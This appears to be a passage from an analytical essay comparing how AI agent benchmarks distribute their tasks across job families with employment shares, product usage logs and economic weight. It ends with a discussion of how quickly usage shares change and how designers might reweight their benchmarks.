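The paper gives two accounts of the human check. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on jobs and 89.3% on skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark, with figures of 92% and 93%. According to the appendix, the students graded GPT-5's answers and didn't choose categories themselves.

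One of the disagreements is relevant to the main finding. A task to build a music recommendation system could be classified as media, because of its purpose, or as computing, because it involves programming. The more often GPT-5 classified such tasks as computing, the more the benchmarks would appear to concentrate on software.

### Where the benchmarks and the jobs differ

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 7.6% of US employment but have far more benchmark tasks than any other job family. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to estimate how much of each occupation's work is digital, and found several job families with a lot of digital work and very few benchmark tasks.

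| Job family | Work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to designers favouring tasks that are easy to describe and whose results are easy to verify. Designers can check a program by running its tests, but they may not know for months whether a management decision was good. For a similar reason, AndroidWorld's designers chose apps that a script could reset and inspect.

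Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the job families and 85.4% of the skills, which matches 13 of 23 families and 35 of 41 skills. A family apparently counts as covered if even one benchmark task falls into it, and by this measure OSWorld covers seven. Wang and colleagues started with categories of work and checked whether any benchmark task falls into them. Yang and colleagues' "Other" category measures coverage in the opposite direction, starting with people's requests to Comet and showing how many fit the taxonomy.

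They report that benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. These percentages come from dividing employment among 41 activities according to how important each one is to each job. An even division would give every activity about 2.4%, so neither skill is unusually minor, and nearly everyone with an office job uses both. The lack of tasks that involve interacting with other people is more informative, because that is a whole group of activities and part of most jobs.

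Wang and colleagues recommend that designers create more tasks for management and legal work, which would show what agents can do in those fields. To decide how much weight to give these tasks, designers would need evidence from managers and lawyers, who may prefer to do some of their digital work themselves.

### Current use, economic weight or unmet need

The weight a benchmark should give to software work depends heavily on the evidence its designers use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools that developers had published to connect agents to other software. The tools came in packages called servers, most of which were for computer and mathematical occupations.

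| Evidence | What it counts | Share for software or computing work |
|---|---|---|
| Comet logs | Requests about programming | 3.7% |
| US employment | Jobs in computer and mathematical occupations | 7.6% |
| Claude.ai, as reported in *How are AI agents used?* | Use related to those occupations | 44% |
| Published agent tools | Servers for those occupations | 66% |
| Published agent tools | Downloads of those servers | 90% |

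The rows measure different things, and programmers who use Comet probably do most of their coding elsewhere. Products also differ in the kind of output people get, not just in topic. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), people received more explanations from the company's chat and office products than from its coding agent, Claude Code. A designer who relied on one product's logs could therefore misjudge how often people want an explanation.

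Weighting tasks by current use is the natural choice when a benchmark score is meant to predict how well an agent would serve its present users. But people stop asking for things an agent does badly, so some of the abilities that most need improvement would get the least weight.

Measures of current use depend on how much weight each user gets. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide their work between ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 26.8% of the average user's output, measured in tokens (small units of text), but 88.3% of all the engineers' output combined, because those who used Codex used it heavily. The first figure weights every engineer equally, while the second gives most of the weight to heavy users. Comet's topic shares count requests,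 so they also give more weight to heavy users.

Economic weight suits a benchmark meant to show how agents might affect paid work. Such a benchmark can include valuable jobs that few people have tried to delegate. But economic weight, like the wage estimates for OSWorld 2.0, provides little information about tasks people do outside work, and roughly 70% of Comet's requests had a personal or educational purpose.

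Unmet need is the hardest to measure, but Perplexity's newer logs suggest it exists. Jeremy Yang reports that 23% of requests to Computer included a work activity that never appeared in requests to Search, or 41% under a looser definition. The comparison used 5,000 requests to each product from the same 5,000 people, so some of these activities may have appeared in searches outside the sample. Still, designers working only from Search logs would probably have missed things that people began requesting once they had a more capable product.

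These aims call for different weights but can often share the same tasks, because readers can weight each category's success rate to fit their purpose. This works only if designers publish scores for every category, and OS-MAP doesn't report a score for each of its domains of everyday need.

### How fast the shares move

Codex's weekly active users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Growth since August 2025 was faster among people who mainly used it for purposes other than software development. Codex works largely with files, commands and connected tools, so it isn't a typical computer-use agent, but how quickly its use changed is relevant to any benchmark that relies on logs.

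Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) also found a change over just three months. The table shows this result alongside three from Johnston and colleagues.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Codex users with at least one request worth an hour or more of skilled human work | 35.4% (December 2025) | 70.2% (May 2026) |
| The same, for eight hours or more | 2.1% (December 2025) | 25.6% (May 2026) |
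| Active Codex users who used a saved set of instructions, called a skill | 5.4% (1 March 2026) | 26.6% (11 June 2026) |
| Share of Claude.ai conversations involving the ten most common tasks | 24% (November 2025) | 19% (February 2026) |

The increase in long requests may overstate how much the typical request has changed. Johnston and colleagues counted people who sent at least one long request, and people who use Codex more have more chances to send one. If 1% of all requests were long, about 5% of people who sent five requests would have sent a long one, compared with about 39% of people who sent 50. The lengths are also a language model's estimates of how long each request would take a person.

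People may also structure their requests differently for longer tasks. In May 2026, the first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Johnston and colleagues infer that people tend to start with the largest part of a job and then make narrower refinements. VenusBench-Mobile's sequential refinement tasks follow the same general pattern, though the jobs are much smaller.

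Johnston and colleagues give the shares of different Codex tasks for only one period, the 28 days before 11 June 2026. Their study shows rapid change in who uses the agent and how much they delegate, but it doesn't track the mix of topics over time. The Claude.ai figures do track the mix of tasks, but changes in it can be hard to interpret. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to coding work that moved from Claude.ai to the company's interface for developers, which Claude Code uses, so that part doesn't mean people wanted less help with coding.

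Comet's usage shares date from autumn 2025, and Perplexity has since replaced the agent they describe. A designer who used them to weight a benchmark would need to update them, but changing the weights every few months would make it hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better agent or an easier mix of tasks. Inflation statisticians face a similar problem, because shopping habits change along with prices, and one of their solutions would work here too. The designer could calculate each new score with both the old and new weights for a while, so that readers can separate the two effects.
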